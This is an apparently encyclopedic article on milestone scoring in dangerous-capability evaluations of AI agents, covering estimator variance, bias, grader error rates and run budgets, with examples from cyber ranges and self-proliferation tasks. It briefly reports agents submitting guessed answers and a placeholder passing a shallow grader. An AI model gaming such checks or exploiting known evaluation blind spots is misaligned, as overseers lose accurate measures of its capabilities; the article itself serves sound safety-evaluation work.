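# Milestone scoring of long agent tasks in dangerous-capability evaluations, and its effect on variance

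## Why long dangerous tasks are split into milestones

Milestone scoring measures how well an AI agent performs a long task that it rarely or never finishes. Evaluators divide the task into checkable intermediate results, called milestones, and either count how many the agent reaches or test the agent on each one separately. They do this mostly in dangerous-capability evaluations, which AI developers and public institutes use to try to find out whether a system could do something seriously harmful, such as attack a company's network or set up copies of itself on rented computers. Complete successes at these tasks can be so rare that evaluators who count only those learn very little from any practical number of attempts. Milestones give evaluators more to count, but they also introduce errors that counting only complete successes avoids.

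### What the evaluations are for

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, persuasion and self-proliferation, in which a model breaks out of its local environment, earns money and buys computing power to run more AI systems. The results are meant to inform decisions about whether to delay or pause a training run, whether to release a model and with what guardrails, and how tightly to secure it.

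*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, ties these evaluations to a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. Evaluators measure the model's performance on proxy tasks that correlate with the harmful capability. These may be multiple-choice questions, free-form answers that a human scores, trials of how much the model helps a person, or activities that an agent carries out itself. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it cannot cause the harm (an "inability safety case").

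Milestones are meant to address a problem that arises in agent tasks. An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it run commands, write code or browse the web. An end-to-end run is one attempt by the agent at the whole task, from its natural start, without help or resets. The end-to-end success rate, p, is the probability that such a run completes the task.

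A developer has reason to care about an agent's probability of success, p, even when it is small. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) observes that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks with severe consequences. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so an agent with p = 0.8% has a 55% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 500. But independence is a strong assumption. If the same gap in the agent's knowledge stops it every time, later attempts add almost nothing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) therefore distinguishes p from the risk of a campaign of many attempts, which also depends on how much progress survives a failure.

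Researchers who study single model outputs have the same problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that many queries elicit a given behaviour with a small but non-zero probability, for instance below 1%, and works out what that implies over many queries. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is computationally infeasible. With agents, plain sampling becomes impractical at much larger probabilities, because a single trial can last many hours.

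### Counting complete successes

The simplest way to estimate p, the probability that the agent completes the task, is to run the agent n times and take the share of runs that succeed. Each run is then like a toss of a weighted coin that lands heads with probability p. If a task has three milestones that the agent must pass in order, and the agent has a 1/5 chance of passing each one it reaches, then p = 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/125, or 0.8%.

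Getting one success takes 1/p runs on average, which is 125 here, but it can take many more. There is a 37% chance that 125 runs contain no success, and an evaluator needs 373 runs for a 95% chance of at least one.

The cost of such a wait can be estimated from tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published in December 2026. In these tests, OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated company network). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models solved the range in every run that went to completion, so nobody needed hundreds of runs there. At the same rates, 125 runs would cost $21,000 and take 1,925 hours of agent time with the first model, or about $54,000 and 5,325 hours with the second. A well-funded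 institute could pay that for one task. If p were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost at the lower price would be $16.8 million.

In practice, evaluators use far fewer runs. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the range results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 rest on ten runs each. If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 97.5% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p at which ten straight failures would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives about 31%. Ten failures therefore do not rule out an agent that succeeds on nearly a third of its attempts, and they certainly cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.8% from one of 8%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the broader point that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower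 bound on the harm a model could do.

The quality of an estimate depends on its variance and its bias. Variance measures how widely the estimate would spread across repeats of the same evaluation. Suppose an evaluation has n = 100 runs, each with a success probability of p = 0.8%. In 45% of such evaluations no run succeeds and the estimate is zero, in 36% exactly one run succeeds and the estimate is 1%, and in the remaining 19% the estimate is 2% or more. The variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/n = 0.000079, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.89 percentage points.

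The importance of a 0.89-point standard deviation depends on p, and it would hardly matter for an agent that succeeds half the time. The relative standard error accounts for this by dividing the standard deviation by the true value, which in the example gives 0.89/0.8, or 111%. Reducing it to 10% would take 12,400 runs and cost about $2.1 million at the lower of the two prices above.

Bias is the gap between an estimate's long-run average and the true value. The share of successful runs is unbiased, since over many repetitions the zeros, ones and twos average out at 0.8%. But suppose a task has two routes to the goal, the agent succeeds by the first in 20% of runs and by the second in 10%, and the grader recognises only the first. The estimate then settles at 20%, although the true rate is 30%. Ten thousand more runs would make the estimate steadier, but it would still be ten points too low.

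### The case for a continuous measure

Besides being costly, counting only complete successes can't show changes in dangerous capability while every model fails the test. In March 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an example protocol for testing whether models can do harmful work autonomously. In it, METR asked for a "continuous and 'evenly-spaced' metric" of dangerous capability instead of a single indicator or threshold. A developer can use such a metric to fit scaling laws, forecast the effect of a change, express a safety buffer in the metric's units and see how close a model is to needing new protective measures.

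METR built its continuous score from many tasks of different lengths. It sorted the tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. It then averaged the success rates within each level, added the averages and converted the total into hours. An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five lowest levels, and zero above them, gets a total of 3.3 and a "horizon" of 1.7 hours. METR acknowledged that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether the score rises smoothly. It also warned that success on a task can vary greatly between repeated runs, even with identical agents and prompts.

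Milestones serve the same purpose inside one long task. In the three-milestone example, if a newer model passes each milestone 40% of the time and the old one 20%, p rises from 0.8% to 6.4%, an eightfold increase. In ten end-to-end runs per model, the old model has a 92% chance of failing every run and the new one has a 52% chance, so there is almost an even chance that the two records look identical. Højmark and colleagues explain that because one mistake can derail a long task, a slightly lower error rate can produce dramatically more complete successes, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

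According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in any attempt. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that its two successors succeeded in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 completed runs. A setup error gave both Astra models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which made the simulation somewhat easier than designed. Still, the rate of complete success rose from 0% to 100% in one generation of models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends milestones in agent tasks so that evaluations can capture more gradual improvement.

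### Two uses of milestones

Evaluators use milestones in two ways, and the resulting numbers do not mean the same thing.

A progress score is the number or share of milestones an agent reaches when it starts at the beginning and nobody intervenes, usually averaged over runs. On The Last Ones, an AISI range with 32 steps, AISI reported that the average rose from 1.7 steps with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, at a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The best single run, at any budget, stopped at 22 steps. The score therefore rose substantially over a period in which p, the probability of completing all 32 steps, could only be estimated as zero. However, an average of 9.8 steps cannot be converted into an estimate of p without further assumptions about where runs fail.

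The milestone method does aim at p. The evaluator starts the agent separately at each milestone, in a prepared state, meaning an environment and history arranged as if the agent had already passed the earlier milestones. The evaluator measures the pass rate from there and multiplies the rates:

p = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × P(pass 3, given 1 and 2) × …

In the running example, about 20 of 100 end-to-end runs pass the first milestone and 4 pass the second, so the evaluator has only about four attempts from which to estimate the pass rate at the third. If 100 separate runs start at each milestone instead, about 20 pass each one. Multiplying the three pass rates (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) gives the same end-to-end success rate of 0.8%, even if no run ever went from start to finish. Spreading the attempts over the whole task lowers the variance of this estimate.

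The multiplication gives the right answer only if every successful run has to pass all the milestones in the chosen order, and only if the agent does as well from the prepared states as from states it reached unaided. Either condition may fail. Højmark and colleagues found that the method has lower variance than counting complete successes, but that it is biased and underestimates the true rate on many realistic tasks.

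### Where the milestone method came from

The milestone method entered AI evaluation with *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the underlying idea to multilevel splitting, a technique from 1951 for estimating the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method with subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate how often a structure or system will fail.

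Phuong and colleagues had four methods for estimating an agent's chance of success, and moved to the next only when the previous one gave no estimate. They first ran the agent on the whole task and, if any runs succeeded, used the share that did as their estimate. If none succeeded, they used the milestone method, with prepared states (golden states) built from a correct solution written by a human. For their self-proliferation tasks, they ran the agent ten times at each milestone. One of these tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, had three milestones: downloading the software, creating the wallet, and generating an address.

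When the agent could not pass a milestone, a human expert chose among several continuations sampled from the model, and the researchers converted the amount of help into a number. As a last resort, they computed the probability that the model would produce the human-written solution exactly, token by token, which required no runs. This method always gives a number, but it covers only one wording of one route to the goal, so the number can be many orders of magnitude below p. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 99% to each token of a 1,000-token solution gets a score of about 1 in 23,000, even though it may well complete the task most of the time.

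The rule for switching methods biases the estimate upward when the first two steps are treated as a single estimator. With ten end-to-end runs at p = 0.8% and an unbiased milestone method, at least one run succeeds in 8% of evaluations, and the estimate is then 10% or more. If the other evaluations counted as zeros, the average over all evaluations would be 0.8%, which is the true rate. But in those other 92%, the evaluator replaces the zero with a milestone estimate that averages 0.8%. The combined procedure therefore averages 0.8% + 0.92 × 0.8%, or about 1.5%, nearly twice the true rate. Overestimating is the less worrying error in a safety test, and the evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the method before seeing any results.

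## Choosing milestones and checking that they were reached

An evaluator has to choose the milestones and their tests before running the agent, and a bad choice biases the estimate. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) is an example from security testing. It has 33 tasks in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and read a secret string, the "flag". Of these, 22 resemble exercises from a cybersecurity course and 11 use real vulnerabilities disclosed between 2014 and 2024. In one simple task, the machine has a weak password and an account with too many privileges.

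### Building the list

The evaluator first writes the goal as a condition that can be tested as true or false, such as "the agent has submitted the contents of the flag file." A goal such as "the agent can break in" is too vague to test.

The evaluator then lists the intermediate results. Gioacchini and colleagues have eight for this task, which they call command milestones: find the machine, identify the service it runs, find the password, log in, notice the excess privilege, become administrator, read the flag and submit it. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on coding agents, recommends defining each stage by a condition the agent must meet rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. One command may modify hundreds of files, while a hard search can take many turns without changing anything.

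For each milestone, the evaluator has to check whether a run could succeed without it. An agent can hardly read the flag here without logging in. But as worded, the first command milestone requires finding the machine with one particular network scanner, and other programs can find it too. Gioacchini and colleagues meant their milestones to be generic, so that any valid route would count. Naming only the result would easily fix the scanner milestone.

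The evaluator next considers the order of the milestones. Peng and colleagues contrast a hundred independent renamings in a code base, which an agent can do in any order, with a database migration in which each of four layers builds on the one below. If two results are both necessary but can come in either order, the evaluator can merge them into one milestone, which the agent passes once both hold.

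Each milestone then needs an acceptance test and a budget, and the budget can strongly affect the results. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (LHTB; Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 46 long computer tasks, and 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. Its successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), had a three-hour limit, and 42% of the solutions arrived after the first hour. The models also took between 23 and 141 seconds per step, so the same time limit gives one agent about six times as many steps as another.

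Splitting a task into stages can increase the total step budget without the evaluator noticing. AutoPenBench allows 30 steps for a course exercise. If an evaluator divided the exercise into six stages and allowed 30 steps for each, the agent would have up to 180 steps, and the product of the stage pass rates would describe an agent with a larger budget than the one in the end-to-end runs. Allowing five steps per stage would keep the total at 30, but an agent that finished one stage early could not use the remaining steps on the next. Peng and colleagues recommend reporting results under both kinds of budget where possible.

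Once the list is complete, the evaluator can check whether it meets the conditions for multiplying pass rates. The prepared states must be fair, every successful run must pass the milestones in the listed order, the last milestone must be the goal itself, and the tests must correctly show whether each milestone was reached. The agent then completes the task exactly when it passes all the milestones.

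### The wallet and the worm

The Bitcoin-wallet task of Phuong and colleagues comes close to meeting these conditions, because the agent needs the software to create the wallet and the wallet to generate an address. Højmark and colleagues identify it as one of a narrow range of tasks on which they expect the milestone method to be more precise than end-to-end runs. The milestones still need careful wording, because an agent could write its own short program to generate a valid address and so never pass a milestone that requires a download.

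Phuong and colleagues also had a "worm" task, involving a program that queries a language model as it spreads between computers. They found it hard to define milestones for this task because what the agent has to do depends heavily on the abilities and behaviour of the queried model. One model might need long instructions and error handling, while another might need only a single sentence. Successful runs would then have no common list of intermediate results, so the evaluator could score only the final outcome.

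The worm is probably the more typical of the two, since Højmark and colleagues judge that most tasks in METR's public suite do not divide easily either. The suite's bug-fixing task, for instance, has no clear order in which to fix the errors.

### Checking the system, the answer or the log

The most direct check is to look at the state of the system. In LHTB a fixed program runs inside the task's container (an isolated virtual computer) when the agent has finished. It reads files, runs tests or contacts a service, and gives each subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1. The task's score is the weighted average

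R = (w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K).

Some subtasks are all-or-nothing, some give partial credit for coming near a target number, and others are scored by the share of game levels or repeated episodes the agent won. If five equally weighted subtasks score 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, R is 0.7, which measures progress rather than the probability of success. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95, 241 scored below 0.05, and 491 fell in between.

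A check at the end of a run misses work that the agent did and then destroyed. By grading every 30 minutes, Li and colleagues found 65 runs in LHTB 2.0 whose final score was more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. State checks also miss what an agent has learned but not yet acted on. In the AutoPenBench task, for example, an agent that notices the excess privilege has not yet changed anything on the machine. A shallow check can also accept work that does not do the task. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, describes a grader that checked only a program's interface and so accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of a plate, regardless of where the damage was. LHTB guards against this by putting most of the weight on hidden test cases that the agent cannot prepare for.

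A hidden state check gives the agent no hint about what to do next if the evaluator withholds the verdict. In LHTB 2.0, however, the software checks each claim of completion and resumes the run if the claim is false, so the agent learns that work remains. These claims are also weak evidence of completion, since 92% of them came from runs that never passed.

Submitted values are easier to check but reveal more about the solution. Højmark and colleagues had their agents submit the answer to each subtask through a tool that compared it with the known answer. This method wrongly fails an agent that solves a subtask but forgets to submit, and it can pass one that guesses, as some of their agents did when they submitted the output of a long program without running it. Software can also fail to recognize a correct answer written in a different form. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a test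 of answer-matching software on 31,266 pairs of equivalent mathematical answers. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so one of them was wrong each time. A random flag avoids the problems of guessing and form, because an agent can hardly guess it and there is only one way to write it. But instructions that list which values to submit also give the agent an outline of the route, so submitted values are unsuitable where finding the route is the hard part.

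Matching the agent's commands against a reference solution reveals nothing to the agent, but it rejects far too many valid solutions. When two different models attempted the same LHTB 2.0 task, on average only 3% of their exact commands were the same. The overlap was still only 18% when Li and colleagues compared just the program and the script or subcommand used with it. Finding a command in the log also doesn't prove that it worked.

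A human who reads the log afterwards can recognise a solution that nobody foresaw, and reveals nothing to the agent either. But human readers cost money, can be inconsistent, and may apply a different standard from the evaluator's. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions. A milestone therefore needs wording precise enough that two readers would look for the same thing.

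In AutoPenBench, Gioacchini and colleagues give GPT-4o the agent's log and one command milestone at a time, and ask at which step, if any, the agent reached it. A person then corrects mistakes. Later work suggests that asking about one milestone at a time is sensible. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), models agreed well with human annotators on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read, but did worse when they had to follow everything the agent did through a long log. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) reports a similar pattern for voice agents. Two model graders matched a code-based check in all 97 cases on whether the agent had used an account tool too early, but agreement was 76 out of 88 on looser assertions about what was said.

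*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that model graders assessing code fixes wrongly accepted failed fixes more often when they came from stronger agents, even on the same task. An evaluator who uses one such grader for an old and a new model will therefore overstate the improvement. Højmark and colleagues advise against model grading on tasks with low success rates, since the model would be grading solutions to problems it cannot reliably solve itself.

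Starting an agent at a milestone usually means telling it what to do there, which could improve its results. In AutoPenBench, an agent working alone solved 21% of the tasks, and one that received subtasks from a person solved 64%. But the person also adapted the instructions to the agent's reports and pointed out mistakes, and the agent began each subtask with a cleared memory, so the division into subtasks explains only part of the gain. Peng and colleagues recommend running one version in which the agent is told the stage's goal and another in which it knows only the goal of the whole task.

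### How errors in the tests multiply

Suppose the true pass rate at a milestone is q, and the test wrongly rejects a share r of passes and wrongly accepts a share a of failures. The measured pass rate is then

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a.

If r is 5% and a is zero, every measured rate is 95% of the true one. With eight milestones, the product of the measured rates is 0.95^8, or 66%, of its true value. An agent that completes the task 10% of the time would therefore appear to complete it 6.6% of the time. A single test with the same error rates at the end of full runs would give 9.5%.

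Wrong acceptances raise the estimate, and they matter most for weak agents, which fail more often. In the three-milestone example with pass rates of 20%, wrongly accepting 5% of failures raises each measured rate to 24% and the product from 0.8% to 1.4%. For an agent that passes each milestone 80% of the time, the product rises only from 51% to 53%.

Actual error rates depend heavily on where the tests come from. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI agent rechecked graded runs. It disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from functional tests written by hand for the purpose, and with 32.4% of those from tests inherited from pull requests (proposed changes to a code base). If each of eight tests wrongly rejected passes at these rates, the product would fall to 89% of its true value with the handwritten tests and to about 4% with the inherited ones. This is only an illustration, because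 the disagreements may include wrong acceptances and the auditing agent may sometimes have been wrong.

Two separate audits of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real code bases, also suggest that tests should be checked before they are reused. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable cases at 15–24%. These figures count defective tasks rather than wrong verdicts, so they don't confirm the 32.4%, but a test written to check one programmer's change can easily be a bad test of someone else's.

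Having a model write the tests may not solve the problem. *Veritas* reports that generated graders err mainly by rejecting correct work, while official graders tend to accept incorrect work. Rejecting correct work is the worse error in a safety evaluation, because it makes the agent look less capable than it is. Across the 19 models in *VerifierBench* (2026), explicit rejections made up between 57% and 100% of generated graders' failures to accept a valid solution. In the remaining failures, the grader returned no valid verdict. Evaluators should count missing verdicts separately so that a grader crash isn't recorded as a failure by the agent.

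The usual safeguard is to require that a reference solution passes every test, as LHTB does. This check is necessary but weak, because a test can accept the reference and still reject other valid solutions. To be 95% confident that a test wrongly rejects fewer than 5% of valid solutions, an evaluator would need to see it accept 59 independently drawn ones in a row (0.95^59 is just under 5%). Few people will write 59 solutions to one milestone. Reading a sample of the runs that the test rejected takes less work and will at least expose the gross errors.

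### Finer and coarser divisions

Gioacchini and colleagues group the eight command milestones of the weak-password task into six broader stage milestones: discovery, infiltration, detection, exploitation, capturing the flag and success. An agent that stops right after logging in has reached four of the eight command milestones and two of the six stage milestones, so its progress score is 50% if command milestones are counted and 33% if stage milestones are counted.

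The gap is larger in LHTB 2.0, where the average score on 30 tasks was 0.221 when graders recorded only complete success and 0.653 on a six-stage scale. Li and colleagues reasonably interpret the difference as progress that pass-or-fail grading misses, but its size depends on where they set the stages. Adding easy stages would raise the average without any change in the agents.

The true product does not change when milestones are merged or split. If an agent passes one milestone 20% of the time and then the next 20% of the time, it passes the merged milestone 4% of the time. The estimate can still change, because each extra milestone adds a test that may be wrong, a state to prepare and a goal to reveal. With the 5% rejection rate used above, the estimate would be 74% of the true value with six tests and 86% with three. The number of milestones also affects how low an upper limit the evaluator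 can place on p after a series of failures.

Peng and colleagues want domain experts to write or review the division of a task into milestones, and benchmark designers to publish it in numbered versions with the benchmark. They accept drafts by a language model if someone tests each acceptance condition against known correct results. They also recommend fixing several reasonable divisions in advance and repeating the analysis under each. If one division of a network attack gives p = 0.5% and another gives 3%, the evaluator should report that range, because choosing a division after seeing the results would let the evaluator choose the estimate.

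## How much variance the product of milestone rates removes

The product of separately measured milestone pass rates usually has lower variance than the share of end-to-end runs that succeed. How much lower depends on how rare success is, where in the task the agent fails, and what each run costs.

### The estimator and its variance

Let p_i be the probability that the agent passes milestone i of k, given that it has passed all the earlier ones. If every successful run passes the milestones in order, p is the product of these rates. To estimate it, the evaluator starts n_i independent runs at milestone i, counts the X_i runs that pass, and multiplies the fractions:

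p̂ = (X_1/n_1) × (X_2/n_2) × … × (X_k/n_k).

Over many repeats, each fraction averages p_i. Because the fractions are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so p̂ averages p and is unbiased.

The condition "given that it has passed all the earlier ones" is essential. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-milestone task in which a hidden factor decides the outcome of a whole campaign of attempts. With probability r every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. If r is 5%, testing each milestone in fresh campaigns gives two pass rates of 5% and a product of 0.25%. But an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true success rate is 5%, twenty times higher.

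Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of the estimator, which Højmark and colleagues simplify to the plain product. The Bayesian version starts from a uniform prior, which treats all pass rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. Its mean estimate for one milestone is (X_i + 1)/(n_i + 2), which pulls low rates upward. With ten runs at each of three milestones and true pass rates of 20%, the estimate averages 25% per milestone, and the product averages 1.6% instead of the true 0.8%. With 100 runs per milestone, the prior matters much less, and the product averages 0.87%.

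The variance of the plain product follows from the average of its square. For a single fraction X_i/n_i, the square averages p_i² + p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i. Since the fractions are independent, these averages multiply too, and

Var(p̂) = [p_1² + p_1(1 − p_1)/n_1] × … × [p_k² + p_k(1 − p_k)/n_k] − p².

The formula is easier to read after dividing by p², which gives the relative variance, the square of the relative standard error. Write f_i = (1 − p_i)/p_i for the odds of failing milestone i, so that an agent with a pass rate of 1/20 has f_i = 19. Then

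Var(p̂)/p² = (1 + f_1/n_1) × … × (1 + f_k/n_k) − 1 ≈ f_1/n_1 + … + f_k/n_k.

The approximation drops products of two or more of the small terms f_i/n_i. For N end-to-end runs, the relative variance is (1 − p)/(Np).

### Two milestones at one in twenty

A task with two milestones, each with a pass rate of 1/20, has an overall pass rate p of 1/400, or 0.25%. With 100 runs at each milestone, f_i/n_i is 0.19 and the exact relative variance of the milestone estimate is 1.19² − 1 = 0.416. With 100 end-to-end runs, the relative variance is 0.9975/0.25 = 3.99. The relative standard errors are 65% and 200%, and the milestone method has 9.6 times less variance. Højmark and colleagues simulated the same example ten million times and got a factor of 9.5.

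The end-to-end estimate is zero whenever all 100 runs fail, which happens in 78% of evaluations. Otherwise it is at least 1%, four times the true value. The milestone estimate is zero only if all 100 runs fail at one milestone or the other, which happens in about 1% of evaluations. It is still imprecise, but it falls within a factor of two of the true value, between 0.125% and 0.5%, in 68% of evaluations.

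Højmark and colleagues prove that this works in general: with N runs at every milestone, the variance of the product is never higher than the variance from N end-to-end runs. Their proof treats the approximate sum as the exact variance, but the result also holds for the exact formula. With two milestones, 1/p = (1 + f_1)(1 + f_2), and the relative variances are

- end-to-end runs: f_1/N + f_2/N + f_1 f_2/N
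- milestone method: f_1/N + f_2/N + f_1 f_2/N²

The two variances differ only in the last term. In the example, f_1 f_2 is 361, which adds 3.61 to the relative variance of the end-to-end runs and 0.036 to that of the milestone method. Additional milestones add more cross terms, and the milestone method divides each by a higher power of N than the end-to-end runs do. The two variances are equal if N is 1 or if the agent is certain to pass all but one of the milestones.

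### Why recording milestones is not enough

It might seem that an evaluator could get the same gain from ordinary end-to-end runs by noting which milestones each run passes and multiplying the conditional rates. Suppose that S_1 of N runs pass the first milestone, S_2 of those pass the second, and so on. The product is

S_1/N × S_2/S_1 × S_3/S_2 × … × S_k/S_(k−1) = S_k/N.

In the product of milestone rates, every count except the first and last cancels, leaving the share of runs that completed the task. If 20 of 100 runs pass the first milestone, 4 pass the second and 1 passes the third and last, the product is 20/100 × 4/20 × 1/4, or 1/100. If no run passes the third, the estimate is zero, however many passed the second. The milestone records help the evaluator see where the agent fails, but they do not reduce the variance of this estimate.

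The gain comes from restarting the agent at later milestones. In N end-to-end runs, milestone i gets on average only N × p_1 × … × p_(i−1) attempts, because the other runs have already failed. With these values of n_i, the sum of f_i/n_i equals (1 − p)/(Np), the relative variance of the end-to-end runs. In the two-milestone example, the sum is 19/100 + 19/5 = 3.99. Almost all of it comes from the second milestone, which only five runs reach on average. Restarting gives that milestone 100 attempts and cuts its contribution from 3.8 to 0.19.

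End-to-end runs are therefore nearly equivalent to a milestone evaluation in which the number of attempts at each milestone depends on how often the agent failed at earlier ones.

### The comparison at equal cost

The factor of 9.6 compares 100 runs at each of two milestones with 100 end-to-end runs. Højmark and colleagues treat the two methods as using roughly equal resources, since each milestone is only a fraction of the task. If an attempt at one milestone uses one unit, the milestone method uses 200 units. The end-to-end runs also use 200 units if every run uses its whole budget, even after it has gone wrong. Many agents do this, as in most of the unsuccessful LHTB runs.

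But if the evaluator's software stops an end-to-end run as soon as it fails a milestone, 95% of the runs use one unit and 5% use two, for an average of 1.05. The 200 units then cover about 190 runs instead of 100. The relative variance falls to 2.09, and the advantage of the milestone method shrinks from a factor of 9.6 to about 5.

The same correction applies to the task with three milestones, each with a 20% pass rate. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% with end-to-end runs costs $2.1 million, or about $860,000 if each run stops at its first failure. The milestone method reaches the same precision with about 1,200 runs at each milestone, for a total of about $200,000 if each of these costs a third of a full run. It therefore reduces the cost by a factor of about ten if failed end-to-end runs continue to the end, and about four if they stop early.

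These figures exclude the work of preparing the starting states, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also leave out of their model. Resampled states come from runs the evaluator has already done at the previous milestone, though someone still has to store and restore them. Golden states require an expert to spend time preparing them.

### Rarer successes and more milestones

The milestone method saves more runs when success is rarer. To get a relative standard error of 50% at p = 1/400, an evaluator needs about 1,600 end-to-end runs, or 40 runs at each of eight equally hard milestones. At p = 1/160,000, the evaluator needs about 640,000 end-to-end runs, which is 400 times as many, but only 123 runs at each of the eight milestones, which is about three times as many.

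When success is common, milestones barely reduce the variance. In one of the ten tasks that Højmark and colleagues used, a simple doubling exercise with eight milestones, the agent succeeded in 96% of end-to-end runs. If the eight milestones were equally hard, the relative standard error with 100 runs would be 2.0% by either method. In nine of the ten tasks the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time, even when a success required every intermediate answer in the right order. The experiments also produced only one milestone estimate per task, which is enough to test whether the estimates agree with end-to-end runs but not to show directly how much the estimates vary. The claim that milestones greatly reduce variance when success is rare therefore depends on the mathematics and the simulations.

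The number of milestones matters too. In simulations that held the end-to-end rate fixed, Højmark and colleagues found that going from one milestone to two brought the largest gain, and that eight milestones were nearly as effective as sixteen. The exact formula gives the same pattern. For p = 1/400, with 100 runs at each of several equally hard milestones, the results are:

| Number of milestones | Pass rate at each | Relative standard error |
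|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end runs) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% |

Adding more milestones cannot reduce the error below about 25%. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, reports that with n runs at each of very many milestones, the variance approaches −p² log(p)/n. The relative variance is then −log(p)/n, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas for end-to-end runs it grows in proportion to 1/p. Bréhier also notes that, for a given number of milestones, the variance is lowest when all the pass rates are equal.

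The table assumes that dividing a milestone in two also halves the resources needed to attempt it. This is wrong if most of those resources go to restoring the environment and reading a long history. If every attempt uses the same resources, however short the stretch it covers, an evaluator with 200 attempts gets a relative standard error of 65% with two milestones, 56% with four, 65% with eight and 88% with sixteen. In that case, milestones with pass rates near 20% give the lowest error. Each further milestone also needs a test, which can be wrong, so there is little reason to go beyond eight in this example even if attempts use few resources.

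### Dividing the runs among the milestones

Equal numbers of runs at every milestone are convenient, but they waste effort on easy ones. Suppose a run at milestone i costs c_i and the total budget is fixed. One more run there lowers the relative variance by about f_i/n_i², so the reduction per unit of cost is f_i/(c_i n_i²). At the best division this quantity is the same for all milestones, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving money from one to another. Solving for n_i gives

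n_i proportional to √(f_i/c_i) = √[(1 − p_i)/(p_i c_i)].

For milestones with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, f_i is 1/9 and 9, and the square roots are 1/3 and 3. At equal cost per run, the evaluator should therefore make nine runs at the hard milestone for every run at the easy one. With 200 runs, making 20 at the easy milestone and 180 at the hard one gives a relative standard error of 24%, compared with 30% for 100 at each. If a run at the hard milestone costs four times as much as one at the easy milestone, the best ratio of hard to easy runs falls from 9 to 4.5.

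The evaluator has to guess the pass rates beforehand, perhaps from a few pilot runs. A rough guess is good enough, since dividing the 200 runs into 50 and 150 raises the variance only 12% above the minimum. But a pilot of ten runs at the hard milestone has a 35% chance of containing no passes, and the evaluator should not then treat the pass rate as zero and give that milestone the whole budget. It is also safer to leave the pilot runs out of the final estimate, because a pass rate that was low by chance in the pilot would otherwise affect both the estimate and the division of runs.

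The order of the milestones affects how much milestone scoring can reduce variance. If the hard milestone comes first and end-to-end runs stop at the first failure, a budget of 200 milestone runs covers about 182 end-to-end runs, of which about 18 reach the easy milestone. That is almost exactly the best division of runs between the two milestones, so the milestone method brings no improvement, and splitting the runs 100 and 100 would do worse than running end to end. If the easy milestone comes first, the same budget covers about 105 end-to-end runs, and their variance is 1.7 times that of the best milestone division. Restarting is most useful when a long, fairly reliable stretch comes before the part the agent usually fails.

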